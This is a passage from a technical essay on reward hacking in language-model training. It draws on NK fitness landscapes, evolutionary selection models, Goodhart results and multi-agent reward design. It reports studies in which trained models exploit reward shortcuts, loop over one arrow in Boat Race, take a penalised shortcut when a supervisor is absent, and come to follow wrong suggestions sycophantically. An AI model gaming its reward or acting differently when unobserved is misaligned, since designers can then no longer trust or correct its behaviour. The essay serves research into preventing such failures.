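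Draghi and Plotkin (2012), in *Selection biases the prevalence and type of epistasis along adaptive trajectories*, simulated adaptive walks on NK landscapes, and their results support the argument about lost gains. Early in a walk, after one part had changed, changes to the parts that interacted with it were less likely to help than they would otherwise have been. The effect was stronger when the first change had brought a larger benefit. They attribute this to regression to the mean. A contribution that has just improved is probably unusually good, so any change that redraws it will probably make it worse.

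Draghi and Plotkin also found that late in a walk, once the easy gains are gone, further progress mostly depends on sign epistasis, an interaction in which an earlier change turns a harmful change into a helpful one. A rugged dimension can therefore keep improving after its early gains, though by a less predictable route.

The order in which parts change also depends on how many contributions they affect. In the simulations, parts that influenced many others were slightly more likely than average to change at the start of a walk, and less likely later. The variance formula suggests why. In the star arrangement with 20 parts, flipping a central part redraws all 20 contributions, while flipping most of the outer parts redraws only one. A central flip can bring a large gain at first, but later it risks losing the improvements already made in the other contributions. For a medical answer, this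 would mean that training first determines whether to treat the case as an emergency and then adjusts the reminders, even if that first choice was wrong.

*Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) defines diminishing-returns epistasis as helpful changes bringing smaller gains in fitter candidates, and increasing-costs epistasis as harmful changes doing more damage in them. The mean change of −aG produces both patterns without any special rule. Draghi and Plotkin warn that experimenters can therefore misread them. Two studies of bacteria had measured smaller benefits in fitter backgrounds and concluded that interactions were slowing adaptation. The same statistical test gave the same result on simulated walks in which interactions were speeding adaptation, and on walks that took steps at random. Likewise, if a training run's gains shrink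 as its reward rises, that alone doesn't show that the reward has diminishing returns built in.

### Which dimension is the hack

The calculation does not determine whether the smooth or the rugged dimension departs from the true objective. Suppose the rugged dimension is the quality of a diagnosis and the smooth one is a count of standard reminders. From a poor start, the first accepted changes mostly improve the diagnosis. The reminders add a little reward at each step, and later changes undo little of that gain, so the hack develops slowly and persists. Reminders supply a growing share of the gain in reward as the diagnosis gets harder to improve.

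Now suppose the smooth dimension counts correct facts, which the judge checks separately, and the rugged one is the judge's quirk of giving extra credit for certain combinations of phrases. The first accepted changes mostly exploit the quirk. But the extra credit depends on exact wording, so later edits tend to destroy it unless the search keeps preserving it. This hack can appear early and then fade as the facts accumulate. Knowing which dimension is smoother therefore helps predict when each will improve, but not whether the improvement is real.

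The calculation assumes that the dimensions are independent, that each flip brings in new table entries, and that the changes are close to normal. The results for the first gain also assume a random starting point and ignore the little information that earlier rejected flips give about it. The normal approximation is weakest for the smooth dimension, because a flip there changes only one contribution. With uniform table entries, that change has a triangular distribution, but using this distribution instead of the normal raises the smooth dimension's share only from 9.1 to 9.2 percent.

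Correlation between dimensions can change the result much more. The general version of the theorem by Ichihara and colleagues adds the covariances, so a dimension's share becomes

(its own variance + its covariances with the other dimensions) / (variance of the total).

In the example with K = 0 and K = 9, the smooth dimension's share is negative when the correlation between the two changes is below about −0.32. At −0.5 the share is about −7 percent, so accepted steps make the smooth dimension worse on average. If the designers care about the smooth dimension, the search harms it from the first step. Concision and coverage might conflict like this, since a sentence that covers another item on the checklist also makes the answer longer.

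Heavy tails matter when selection is strong. With normally distributed changes, a dimension supplies the same expected fraction of a large gain as of a small one. If extreme values are more common in one dimension, that dimension supplies a growing share of the gain as the search selects for larger total changes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises mathematical work on a similar problem, in which the proxy is the true goal plus an error. If the goal has the heavier tail, strong optimisation remains useful. As the error's tail gets heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates falls to zero and can then turn negative, so that further optimisation lowers the goal. The proofs cover specific families of distributions. Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since an error can grow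 along any quality that the proxy leaves out, but they also say that nobody can measure the relevant tails in advance.

### One critical criterion and two easy ones

NK landscapes are random, but designers can also create interactions deliberately, by giving reward only when several criteria are met together. For example, a rubric might have three equally weighted criteria that are met independently of one another. Suppose a policy meets the critical one, perhaps a correct decision about urgency, in 2 percent of its answers, and each of the two easy ones in 60 percent.

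Under a sum, the expected reward is 0.02 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.22. Raising the chance of meeting any criterion by one percentage point adds 0.01, whichever criterion it is. Under a joint condition, the expected reward is 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0072. The marginal value of each criterion is now the product of the other two probabilities:

- for the critical criterion, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- for each easy criterion, 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012

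The joint condition pays 30 times as much for progress on the critical criterion as for the same progress on an easy one.

This comparison assumes that a percentage point is equally hard to gain everywhere, which is unlikely. A policy learns from differences between its own samples, and it rarely produces an answer that meets the critical criterion. In a common simple model of a policy, each probability p depends on a parameter of its own through a logistic curve, and a small change in the parameter moves p in proportion to p(1 − p). That factor is 0.0196 for the critical criterion and 0.24 for each easy one. Multiplying it by the marginal value gives the push that each criterion receives:

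| | Push on the critical criterion | Push on each easy criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0196 | 0.24 |
| Joint condition | 0.0071 | 0.0029 |

Under the sum, each easy criterion gets about 12 times the push of the critical one, although the rubric rewards all three equally. The joint condition reverses the order, but the critical criterion gets only about 2.4 times the push of each easy one, not 30 times. Compared with the sum, the joint condition cuts the push on the easy criteria by a factor of 83, which blocks the shortcut, but it also cuts the push on the critical one by a factor of 2.8, which slows honest progress.

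Small groups of samples make the slowdown worse. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained models with eight samples per prompt, and point out that a group whose samples all succeed or all fail produces no update. With a joint success rate of 0.0072, the chance that all eight fail is

(1 − 0.0072)⁸ ≈ 0.94.

So about 94 percent of groups get no reward, and the policy learns nothing from them. A group would need 96 samples to have an even chance of containing one success. The sum has a related problem that is easier to miss, because the reward keeps rising while most updates carry no information about the critical criterion. About 98 percent of groups contain answers that differ on any given easy criterion, but only 15 percent contain even one answer that meets the critical one.

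In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer questions with the help of a memory and gave the main reward only for an exact match with the reference answer. That reward stayed at 0.0 for several hundred steps. The model could earn only a separate reward for correct formatting, so its total never rose above 0.2. After the researchers switched to a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words, the main reward reached 0.23 by step 5. A condition too strict for the policy to meet can therefore leave it with only the easy part of its reward to improve.

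Partial credit restores the slope, but it may bring the shortcut back, because an answer can share words with the reference and still be wrong. Another remedy is to choose training prompts that the model solves about half the time, because the variance p(1 − p) of a pass-or-fail reward is highest when the success rate p is one half. At a success rate of 0.0072, the variance is about 35 times lower. Singh and colleagues trained small models on mathematics problems whose predicted success rate was nearest to one half. Accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points on one model and 0.8 on another for the same number of generated tokens. Scoring intermediate steps can also fill in a flat stretch of the reward. Singh and colleagues tried this by sampling several continuations from each partial solution and measuring how often they reached a correct answer. The continuations used 91 percent of all generated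 tokens, and with an equal token budget the model ended 14.3 points below one trained on final answers alone.

Designers can also make only part of the reward conditional. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that gives an easy reward only if a harder one has reached a threshold. With the three criteria here, the critical one is worth a point by itself, and the two easy ones count only when it is met. The expected reward is then 0.02 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 0.044. The marginal value is 2.2 for the critical criterion and 0.02 for each easy one, a ratio of 110. Because a single answer that meets the critical criterion is enough for a group to get some reward, 85 percent of groups get none, compared with 94 percent under the full joint condition. By these calculations the rule is better in both respects, but 85 percent is still high because the policy meets the critical criterion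 too rarely, and combining the scores differently can't change that.

Flat stretches and conflicting interactions also make each other worse. On the variable-length landscapes of Defoin Platel and colleagues, a simulated population of 1,000 strings found the best solution less often as K rose, and the decline was steeper when parts needed longer runs of letters to count. This suggests avoiding joint conditions among reward criteria that already conflict in the text, since a policy would have to cross a flat stretch to reach places where the next step may lower the reward.

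### Strong selection on noisy scores

Random noise in a score is like an extreme case of a rugged dimension. It affects which candidates the search keeps, but the noise is different at the next measurement, so none of the gain from it lasts. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) studies how such noise affects evolution over many generations.

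Each individual in the model has a genetic value, equal to its parent's value plus a random mutation, and a visible score, equal to its genetic value plus noise. In each generation, the M individuals out of N with the highest visible scores become the parents of the next generation, but they pass on only their genetic values. This is similar to a breeder choosing animals by their performance on a single day.

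One might expect that choosing fewer parents always speeds up improvement. Talyigás and colleagues found that it does so only up to a point, after which stricter selection slows improvement down. They measure selection by the exponent γ in M = N^γ, so a smaller γ means fewer parents. The noise enters through μ, the spread of the mutations divided by the spread of the noise. For very large populations, and for distributions with exponential tails, the best exponent is

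γ_c = [m/(m + 1)] × [1 − μ/(2 − mμ)],

where m is 1/μ rounded down to a whole number. If the noise has three times the spread of the mutations, μ is 1/3 and γ_c is 1/2. In a population of 100,000, improvement would then be fastest with about 316 parents. With noise of twice the spread, the best number falls to about 46. These are rough figures, since the formula describes the limit of very large populations and real ones approach that limit slowly.

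On the lenient side of the threshold, selection always keeps the individuals with the best genetic values, which Talyigás and colleagues call selection of the fittest. On the strict side, called selection of the luckiest, the score needed to survive is higher than anyone's genetic value, so every survivor needs a lot of luck. The few individuals with outstanding genes usually have ordinary luck and drop out. If the noise has a smaller spread than the mutations, the threshold disappears and choosing fewer parents keeps helping.

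Talyigás and colleagues describe the slowdown as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They stress that short-term responses to selection don't reveal the slowdown, which emerges over generations as the population keeps losing its best genes. A team that tests a stricter selection rule for only a few rounds could therefore miss the harm.

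A training method that learns only from the top-scoring answer in each group might have a similar problem if the judge's scores are noisy, though nobody appears to have tested the threshold in that setting. The comparison is limited because luck is not inherited in the model, whereas a policy can learn a judge's consistent preference for long answers and keep producing them. A systematic error in a reward therefore behaves like a heritable trait, and averaging over more samples will not remove it.

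## How far training a policy resembles an adaptive walk

An adaptive walk moves a single candidate, but a language model in training gives some probability to every possible answer to a prompt. An update shifts these probabilities by adjusting billions of continuous parameters. Answers to different prompts depend on the same parameters, so an update that improves one behaviour also changes others.

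Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a case of this. The company trained Beam partly on tasks in which a simulated user left out information that the model had to ask for. Afterwards, Beam also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The company had to add two graders to the reward for conversations, one penalising needless content such as follow-up questions and the other penalising answers that asked for clarification instead of helping. Nobody can list in advance what a change to a network's parameters will affect, as one can list the contributions that a flip will redraw in the NK model.

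### Three landscapes for one reward

Whether a reward has false peaks (local peaks that aren't the highest) depends on what counts as a candidate. A candidate can be an output, a setting of the parameters, or the frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each situation.

In the three-part NK example from earlier, a walk can get stuck at 000, with a value of 0.5, although 111 has a value of 0.8. If a policy produces all eight candidates and can adjust each one's probability separately, 000 is no longer a false peak. The policy's expected reward is the sum of each candidate's probability times its value, so moving one percentage point of probability from 000 to 111 adds 0.003, and the policy never has to pass through a worse state. This works only if the policy sometimes produces 111.

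When a policy's answers share parameters, training can end at different local peaks depending on where it starts, as an adaptive walk can. For example, a policy might have only three parameters, the probabilities of switching on parts 1, 2 and 3, and make the three choices independently. If each probability starts at 10 percent, the policy produces 111 once in every thousand answers. Raising the three probabilities then changes the expected reward at rates of −0.24, −0.13 and −0.05, so training lowers all of them and ends at 000. If each probability starts at 50 percent, the same procedure ends at 111. A real network lies somewhere between this policy and one that can set the probability of every answer separately, because it can learn to make certain choices together.

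*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives an example of climbing over parameters. An agent was trained to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese, which lay in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed firmly for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and in the last phase it went straight to the cheese. The shortfall from the best possible reward fell in steps, while an estimate of the policy's complexity rose in steps. The earlier strategies lasted for a while, but they weren't peaks, because training eventually left them.

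### Hacking without false peaks

The landscape over frequencies supplies the strongest objection to explaining reward hacking by ruggedness. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy by how often it takes each action a in each state s, counting later steps for less:

η(s, a) = sum over steps t of γᵗ × P(the policy is in s and takes a at step t)

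Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in these frequencies. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, the achievable frequencies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never act at random. The reward has no false peaks on this polytope, because it rises steadily along the straight line from any suboptimal policy's frequencies to those of an optimal policy.

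Hacking can occur even when the optimiser doesn't get stuck at false peaks. Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, trees and environments with random transitions, and drew a random true reward for each. They made ten proxies per environment by blending the true reward with another random reward in different proportions. They then used a planning method that doesn't get stuck at false peaks to compute policies for each proxy under increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true reward first rose and then fell as the pressure increased. This rate applies to random rewards in small environments and is not an estimate for language models.

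Their geometric explanation follows the path that always moves in the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch of this path raises both. Then the path hits a face of the polytope, where some frequency has reached its limit, and continues along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. The direction changes again at each new face, and the risk of lowering the true reward grows because the proxy gains less per unit of distance each time.

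A medical answer of limited length can illustrate this. Suppose the policy divides the available space between clinical reasoning, reminders and nothing. Per unit of space, the proxy pays 1 for reasoning and 2 for reminders, while the patient gains 1 from reasoning and 0.2 from reminders. Following the steepest path by hand gives these results:

| Stage | Reasoning | Reminders | Unused | Proxy reward | True reward |
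|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| The answer is full | 10% | 90% | 0% | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.0 | 0.20 |

The policy first fills the empty space with reminders, which helps the patient slightly. Once the answer is full, the policy can add reminders only by deleting reasoning. Both rewards are plain sums over a smooth landscape, and the harm comes from the length limit.

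Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule. If the designers know that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's reward vector, leaving out any component that doesn't affect how policies rank. In the example θ is 79 degrees, and the rule stops training exactly when the answer is full. In their experiments the rule prevented every drop in true reward, but it also gave up an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The example shows why, since the rule stops training at a true reward of 0.28, while an answer made entirely of reasoning would have a true reward of 1.0. The designers also need to know an upper limit on the angle, and if their figure is too low, the protection can fail completely.

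### GRPO as selection among samples

GRPO favours the better answers in each group, much as natural selection favours the fitter variants in a population. Reflection AI turned the comparison into a forecasting tool. Let p be the fraction of sampled answers that show some behaviour, and let g be the number of within-group standard deviations by which those answers outscore the rest. If L is the log-odds of the behaviour, ln(p/(1 − p)), then training changes it at the rate

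dL/dt ≈ 2c × g × p(1 − p),

where c is a constant of the training set-up. A behaviour spreads if g is positive, dies out if it is negative and stays at its starting level if it is near zero.

In the textbook equation for natural selection, L grows at a constant rate, however rare the variant is. The extra factor p(1 − p) in Reflection AI's equation makes rare variants spread much more slowly. Going from 1 percent to 50 percent takes about twice as long as going from 10 percent to 50 percent under the textbook equation, but eight times as long under Reflection AI's. This favours shortcuts that the model already uses. Suppose 20 percent of answers contain reminders, which are worth 0.2 standard deviations, and 1 percent contain a well-reasoned decision about urgency, which is worth a full standard deviation. If each spread on its own at a constant g, the reminders would reach half of all answers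 in less than a third of the time. The research group Geodesic describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*.

Reflection AI fitted c on one training run and used it to predict how much each component of the reward would rise in other runs. It made these predictions with a companion equation, in which reward rises in proportion to its standard deviation within groups. Across 318 runs, predicted and actual gains correlated at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a forecast based only on the best score among several samples. The behaviour equation, using measurements from before training, also predicted whether changes to the reward would amplify or suppress particular misbehaviours, and the company used such forecasts to reduce needless formatting. These results support treating GRPO as selection, at least over the length of a normal training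 run.

Selection also reduces variety. *MS-TTRL* (2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning made a model's single answers more accurate but lowered the chance that at least one of many samples was correct. A policy that began as a varied population may therefore end up close to a single candidate with a few variants, and training most resembles an adaptive walk at that point.

### Traits that spread without being rewarded

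A trait can spread even if the reward ignores it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show this with the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe evolution. Let s be an answer's score on some trait, such as flattery, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of the trait then changes by

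Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two. (The full equation has a second term for cases in which an answer's trait score itself changes.) If the answers that training reinforces also tend to be flattering, flattery increases, whatever the reason for the association.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model that solved multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, the model ended up ignoring them. When they were right 75 or 90 percent of the time, two of three runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. At 50 percent, one of three runs did. Guessing among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so following suggestions increases reward early in training only if they are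 right more often than that.

The runs that ended this way look like walks that stopped at a lower peak. If 75 percent of suggestions are right, a model that always follows them earns 75 percent of the reward. A model trained without suggestions answered 99 percent of the test questions correctly. But each run lasted only 100 updates, so the models may have been on a stretch of slow improvement rather than at a peak.

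Estimates from the Price equation matched the measured changes closely, with an average error below 0.016 at the end of training. Because the equation is an identity that holds for any change in probabilities, the match mainly shows that the sampling worked. Soubki and colleagues say that the equation accounts for past changes but doesn't forecast future ones.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) is about which training pressures make a trait more common. Van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring these pressures, and verify it on several training pipelines and models. One pressure may be the variety of the training. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training favours reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn reward and does that. With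 enough variety in the toy model, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it starts very rare.

If training divides its updates equally among 50 environments, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced in at most 2 percent of the updates, while a strategy that works everywhere can be reinforced in all of them. The same reasoning may apply to reward dimensions, though this is an inference. A confident tone or a list of reminders can earn reward on every medical prompt, but knowing how to recognise meningitis earns it only on prompts about meningitis. Training on a wide range of cases would then favour qualities that all the answers share, which are often superficial.

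### Locking into a strategy

Selection can't favour a behaviour that the policy never produces. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied this with text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small environments built in 2017 to test for unsafe behaviour. Some of these environments keep two scores, an observed reward that the agent trains on and a hidden one that measures what the designers want. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models scored poorly on both measures and showed no gap between them, but training created one.

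They attribute the failures to the models' initial competence. A model that can already read the grid heads for the nearest reward, GRPO reinforces this, and the model never tries the safer route. Results from three environments suggest this explanation fits some cases better than others.

In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile where the agent loses points only if a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter agent took the shortcut, so its observed reward reached about 40 and its hidden reward about 25. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut is probably the best path under the observed reward, so a better search would still find it. In support of this, when a prompt told the model to explore, it tried more routes at first but still settled on the shortcut once it had found it.

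In Boat Race, the agent should drive laps but earns points for each arrow it crosses in the right direction. The trained models moved back and forth over one arrow, earning an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Çağatan and Zhao argue that the models never sampled a full lap. However, a much larger model that drove laps without this training earned an observed reward of only 24. This difference of about 2 would have given GRPO little basis for favoring laps even if the policy had sampled them.

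The clearest false peak appears in Island Navigation, where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. The agent loses a point for every step and water ends the episode, so drowning quickly scores better than wandering around. Most of the models learned to head for the water. In one run, the largest model reached the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum. Heading for the water resembles an adaptive walk that stops at a low peak, but it isn't reward hacking, because the observed reward is also the true objective.

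Çağatan and Zhao also tried to fix the failures with better credit assignment, which means working out which step of an attempt led to the reward. They used GiGPO, a method that compares the actions that different attempts took from the same state. On Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation it led to the same outcomes as GRPO, since comparing steps doesn't help if no attempt contains the better one. A longer record of past moves didn't help on Absent Supervisor either. A small bonus for randomness changed nothing important, since random variation in single words rarely adds up to a consistently different route, and a bonus ten times larger made the models incoherent.

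### Random perturbations and flat regions

Evolution strategies are closer to random mutation than GRPO is. They add random noise to all the parameters, score each noisy copy of the model, and move the parameters towards the copies that scored well. On average, they climb a smoothed version of the reward landscape, in which each point's height is the average reward in the region around it.

Blurring lowers narrow peaks more than broad ones. Along a single direction, a bell-shaped peak of height h and width w has a blurred height of

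h × w / √(w² + σ²),

where σ is the size of the noise. With σ = 0.1, a narrow peak of height 1.0 and width 0.1 shrinks to 0.71. A lower but broader peak, of height 0.9 and width 1, stays at about 0.90 and becomes the better target. Gradient regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for steep slopes from the training objective, has a related effect because narrow peaks have steep sides.

By this mathematics, both methods should help against hacks that depend on exact parameter values, but they should also hinder real skills that depend on them. They offer little protection against a judge's bias toward long answers, because that bias tends to create a broad slope. How useful they are depends on whether the hacks in a given reward are narrower than the real improvements in the landscape over parameters, which can't be determined from the shape of the landscape over outputs.

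### Which landscape results carry over

Unlike a strict adaptive walk, a policy can cross a valley by sampling answers on the far side, so we can learn little about a trained policy from the number of peaks over outputs. Suppose two changes help only together, and each appears independently in 1 percent of answers. Both then appear in one answer out of 10,000. The arithmetic runs of Soubki and colleagues produced 12,800 answers each, so we would expect about one answer per run to contain both changes. Reflection AI generated more than 100 million attempts while training Beam, and about 10,000 of them would contain both changes if the combination were equally likely in every attempt.

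A policy can sample a combination of two changes and still not learn it. If the policy makes the changes independently, each usually appears without the other and lowers the reward. The policy will then make a change more often only if the gain with the other change is more than 99 times the loss without it. Reciprocal sign epistasis therefore remains an obstacle when the model makes the changes independently, but it is much less of one when the starting model has already learned to make them together.

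The formulas for the length of a walk don't carry over to training, because they count single changes and an update makes many at once. A flip erases a fraction (K + 1)/N of earlier gains, but no one has measured an equivalent in a network, although Beam's unnecessary questions show that updates do disturb behaviour elsewhere.

The result on shares of the gain transfers best to policy training, because Ichihara and colleagues proved a version of it for the samples that GRPO compares. A rugged reward dimension can vary greatly under random edits and still contribute almost nothing to training if all the sampled answers score the same on it. *PRICE-RL*, a method for designing biological sequences, addresses this limit by splitting each update into a part that reweights variants the policy already produces and a part that moves it towards new ones.

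A smooth reward also protects less against hacking than the landscape picture might suggest. Making a reward additive can remove false peaks, but Karwowski and colleagues found hacking even without false peaks.

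## Local goals and global goals in organisation models and multi-agent learning

In the example of the medical answer with a length limit, a rule that rejected any change that lowered the score for either reasoning or reminders would have stopped the policy as soon as the answer reached the limit. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, studied a rule of this kind in a model of a firm with several goals and found that it blocks nearly all improvement when there are enough goals.

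### A veto for every goal

Michael Jensen argued that managers who must maximise several things at once cannot make a reasoned decision, yet Marshall Meyer reported that firms commonly track fifty to sixty top-level measures. Ethiraj and Levinthal adapted the NK model to several goals to study how a firm copes with having so many.

The firm in Ethiraj and Levinthal's model makes 24 yes-or-no decisions, six in each of four departments. Every decision contributes a random number between 0 and 1 to every goal, and the firm's score on a goal is the average of the 24 contributions. The contributions to different goals are drawn independently, so the goals are only weakly correlated. In each period the firm tries reversing one randomly chosen decision. Each simulation lasts 250 periods, and Ethiraj and Levinthal average the results of 250 repetitions.

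The firm rejects any change that lowers its score on any goal, however much the change raises the others. Ethiraj and Levinthal chose this rule because research in psychology and economics suggests that people struggle to put different goals on a common scale. The researchers average the scores only to report results, and the managers in the model never see the average.

When the decisions didn't interact, average performance reached about 0.66 with one goal and 0.58 with two. With eight goals it stayed at its starting level of 0.5. A short calculation that is not in their paper reproduces these numbers. A decision is worth reversing for one goal with probability 1/2, and for G independent goals at once with probability (1/2)^G. A worthwhile reversal gains 1/3 on each goal on average, since that is the mean distance between two random numbers. The expected final score is therefore

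1/2 + (1/3) × (1/2)^G.

The same model also shows how the firm would have done if it had kept every change that raised the sum of the goals:

| Number of goals | Final average under the veto | Final average under the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

With eight goals, only one reversal in 256 passes the veto, and in about 91 percent of simulations none of the 24 possible reversals does. A firm that uses the sum can keep changing, but a typical change that it accepts makes about three of the eight goals worse. Ethiraj and Levinthal acknowledge that their problem becomes "trivial" if managers can reduce all the effects of a decision to one number, and that many of their results would then no longer hold.

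Interactions between decisions made little difference. With 120 interactions, five per decision, the firm did slightly better with one, two or four goals, but it still froze with eight. Letting the firm change a quarter of its decisions at once, every 25 periods, didn't alter the results either. A large random change has to pass the same eight tests, so the veto is more of an obstacle here than the size of the steps.

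### One goal, separate goals or goals in rotation

Ethiraj and Levinthal tried three remedies on the firm with interacting decisions. Each limits the goals that managers consider at one time, but the final evaluation still averages all the goals.

Under goal myopia, the whole firm pursues one randomly chosen goal throughout and ignores the rest. Average performance rose above the frozen baseline, but by less when there were more goals. All the expected improvement comes from the chosen goal. The other goals have independent tables, so changes that help the chosen goal are as likely to help them as to harm them.

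Goal separation gives each department its own goals, one each when the firm has four goals and two each when it has eight. All three remedies worked about equally well with four goals, but separation worked best with eight. If decisions didn't interact, separation and myopia would give the same average, about 0.52 with eight goals, so separation's advantage apparently depends on the interactions. Even when the averages are equal, myopia puts the whole gain into one goal, while separation spreads it over all eight.

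The last remedy is rotation, in which the firm pursues one goal at a time and switches every 63 periods with four goals or every 32 with eight. Overall performance fell sharply after a switch, mainly because the firm performed worse on the goal it had just left. The earlier calculation of lost gains suggests that, with 24 decisions and five interactions each, one reversal made for the sake of another goal erases on average a quarter of the accumulated gain, and five erase about three quarters. The improvement was smaller with eight goals, and Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that 32 periods are too few for local search to make much progress on a complex landscape.

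The best remedy also depends on how the goals are correlated. In simulations where the correlations happened to be positive, myopia did best because progress on one goal carried over to the others. Rotation did better than myopia when the correlations were negative, since pursuing a single goal then set back progress on the others.

All three remedies also use a narrower test than the baseline veto. A change has to improve only the results of the department that makes it, rather than those of the whole firm. This could explain part of the difference between the remedies and the baseline. The narrower test is a disadvantage when departments depend heavily on one another, and myopia and separation became less effective as interactions between departments increased.

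### What the veto implies for rewards

A reward built like the veto would count an answer as better only if it were better on every reward dimension. In the model, the veto protects every goal but blocks almost every change. It may block fewer changes with real reward dimensions, because answers that are good in one way tend to be good in others. If the changes on eight dimensions are normally distributed and every pair correlates at 0.5, a random change has a 1 in 9 chance of improving all of them, compared with 1 in 256 if the dimensions are independent.

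Ethiraj and Levinthal describe the rule in words as requiring a gain on at least one goal and no loss on the others, but their equation requires a gain on every goal. The two versions are equivalent in the model, because every decision affects every goal and exact ties almost never occur. They would differ greatly on a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, where most edits leave most verdicts unchanged. Adding a reminder to drink water would pass the rule as described in words, since it satisfies one more criterion and fails none. The equation would rule out that edit, along with nearly every real improvement.

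The model offers little evidence about reward hacking itself. Its goals conflict, but the firm measures each one perfectly and the final evaluation uses the same goals, so there is no flawed proxy to exploit. No version of the veto protects against reminders burying the urgent advice if no criterion measures whether they do.

Other work that Ethiraj and Levinthal review is closer to reward hacking. Their title alludes to Steven Kerr's 1975 article on the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. The article showed that imperfect measurement distorts effort even when employees and the firm want the same thing. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that employees move effort from hard-to-measure goals to easy-to-measure ones, unless the goals support each other. Weaker incentives can then be the best policy, which is an economic counterpart to the stopping rule of Karwowski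 and colleagues.

### Factoredness and learnability

A department that considers only its own results is like an agent with a local reward. Researchers on multi-agent learning, in which several programs learn in the same environment, have studied when such rewards serve the whole system. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) distinguish a local reward, based on the part of the system an agent can observe directly, from a global reward, which rewards every agent for the performance of the whole system. A global reward gives agents a common aim, whereas local rewards can set them against each other, but the effects of hundreds of other agents on a global reward may obscure each agent's own contribution.

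Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system *factored* if a change by one agent, with the others held fixed, raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the global reward. Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, define the degree of factoredness as the share of an agent's possible changes that move its own reward and the global reward in the same direction.

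*Learnability* measures how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own actions:

learnability = (change in the agent's reward when only that agent changes) / (change in the agent's reward when only the others change)

A global reward is perfectly factored but usually has low learnability in a large system. If a reward ignores the other agents, it has infinite learnability but may point an agent in the wrong direction. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a system usually cannot be factored and also have infinite learnability for every agent.

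The *difference reward* is a compromise. Let G(z) be the global reward when the system is in state z, and let G(z₋ᵢ) be the global reward with agent i's contribution removed. Agent i then receives

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ).

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change by that agent alters Dᵢ and G by the same amount. This makes the difference reward factored. The subtraction also removes much of the variation that the other agents cause, which usually makes the reward easier to learn from than G.

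### A crowded beach

Devlin and colleagues illustrate these rewards with 100 agents who choose between five sections of a beach. A section with x people has a value of

x × e^(−x/7),

which is highest when x is 7. The global reward is the total over all sections. There are far too many agents for the beach, so the best arrangement puts seven people on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth.

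Suppose the sections hold 7, 7, 7, 8 and 71 people, and one agent on the section of eight can move to the crowded one next to it. The formulas give the following rewards for that agent:

| Reward | If the agent stays | If the agent moves |
|---|---|---|
| Local (value of the agent's section) | 2.551 | 0.002 |
| Global (total value of all sections) | 10.280 | 10.303 |
| Difference | −0.0239 | −0.0003 |

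The agent completes the best arrangement by moving, but loses almost all of its local reward. The local reward also gives people a reason to leave the crowded section for the pleasant ones. If they kept doing so until each section held 20 people, the total would be only about 5.7.

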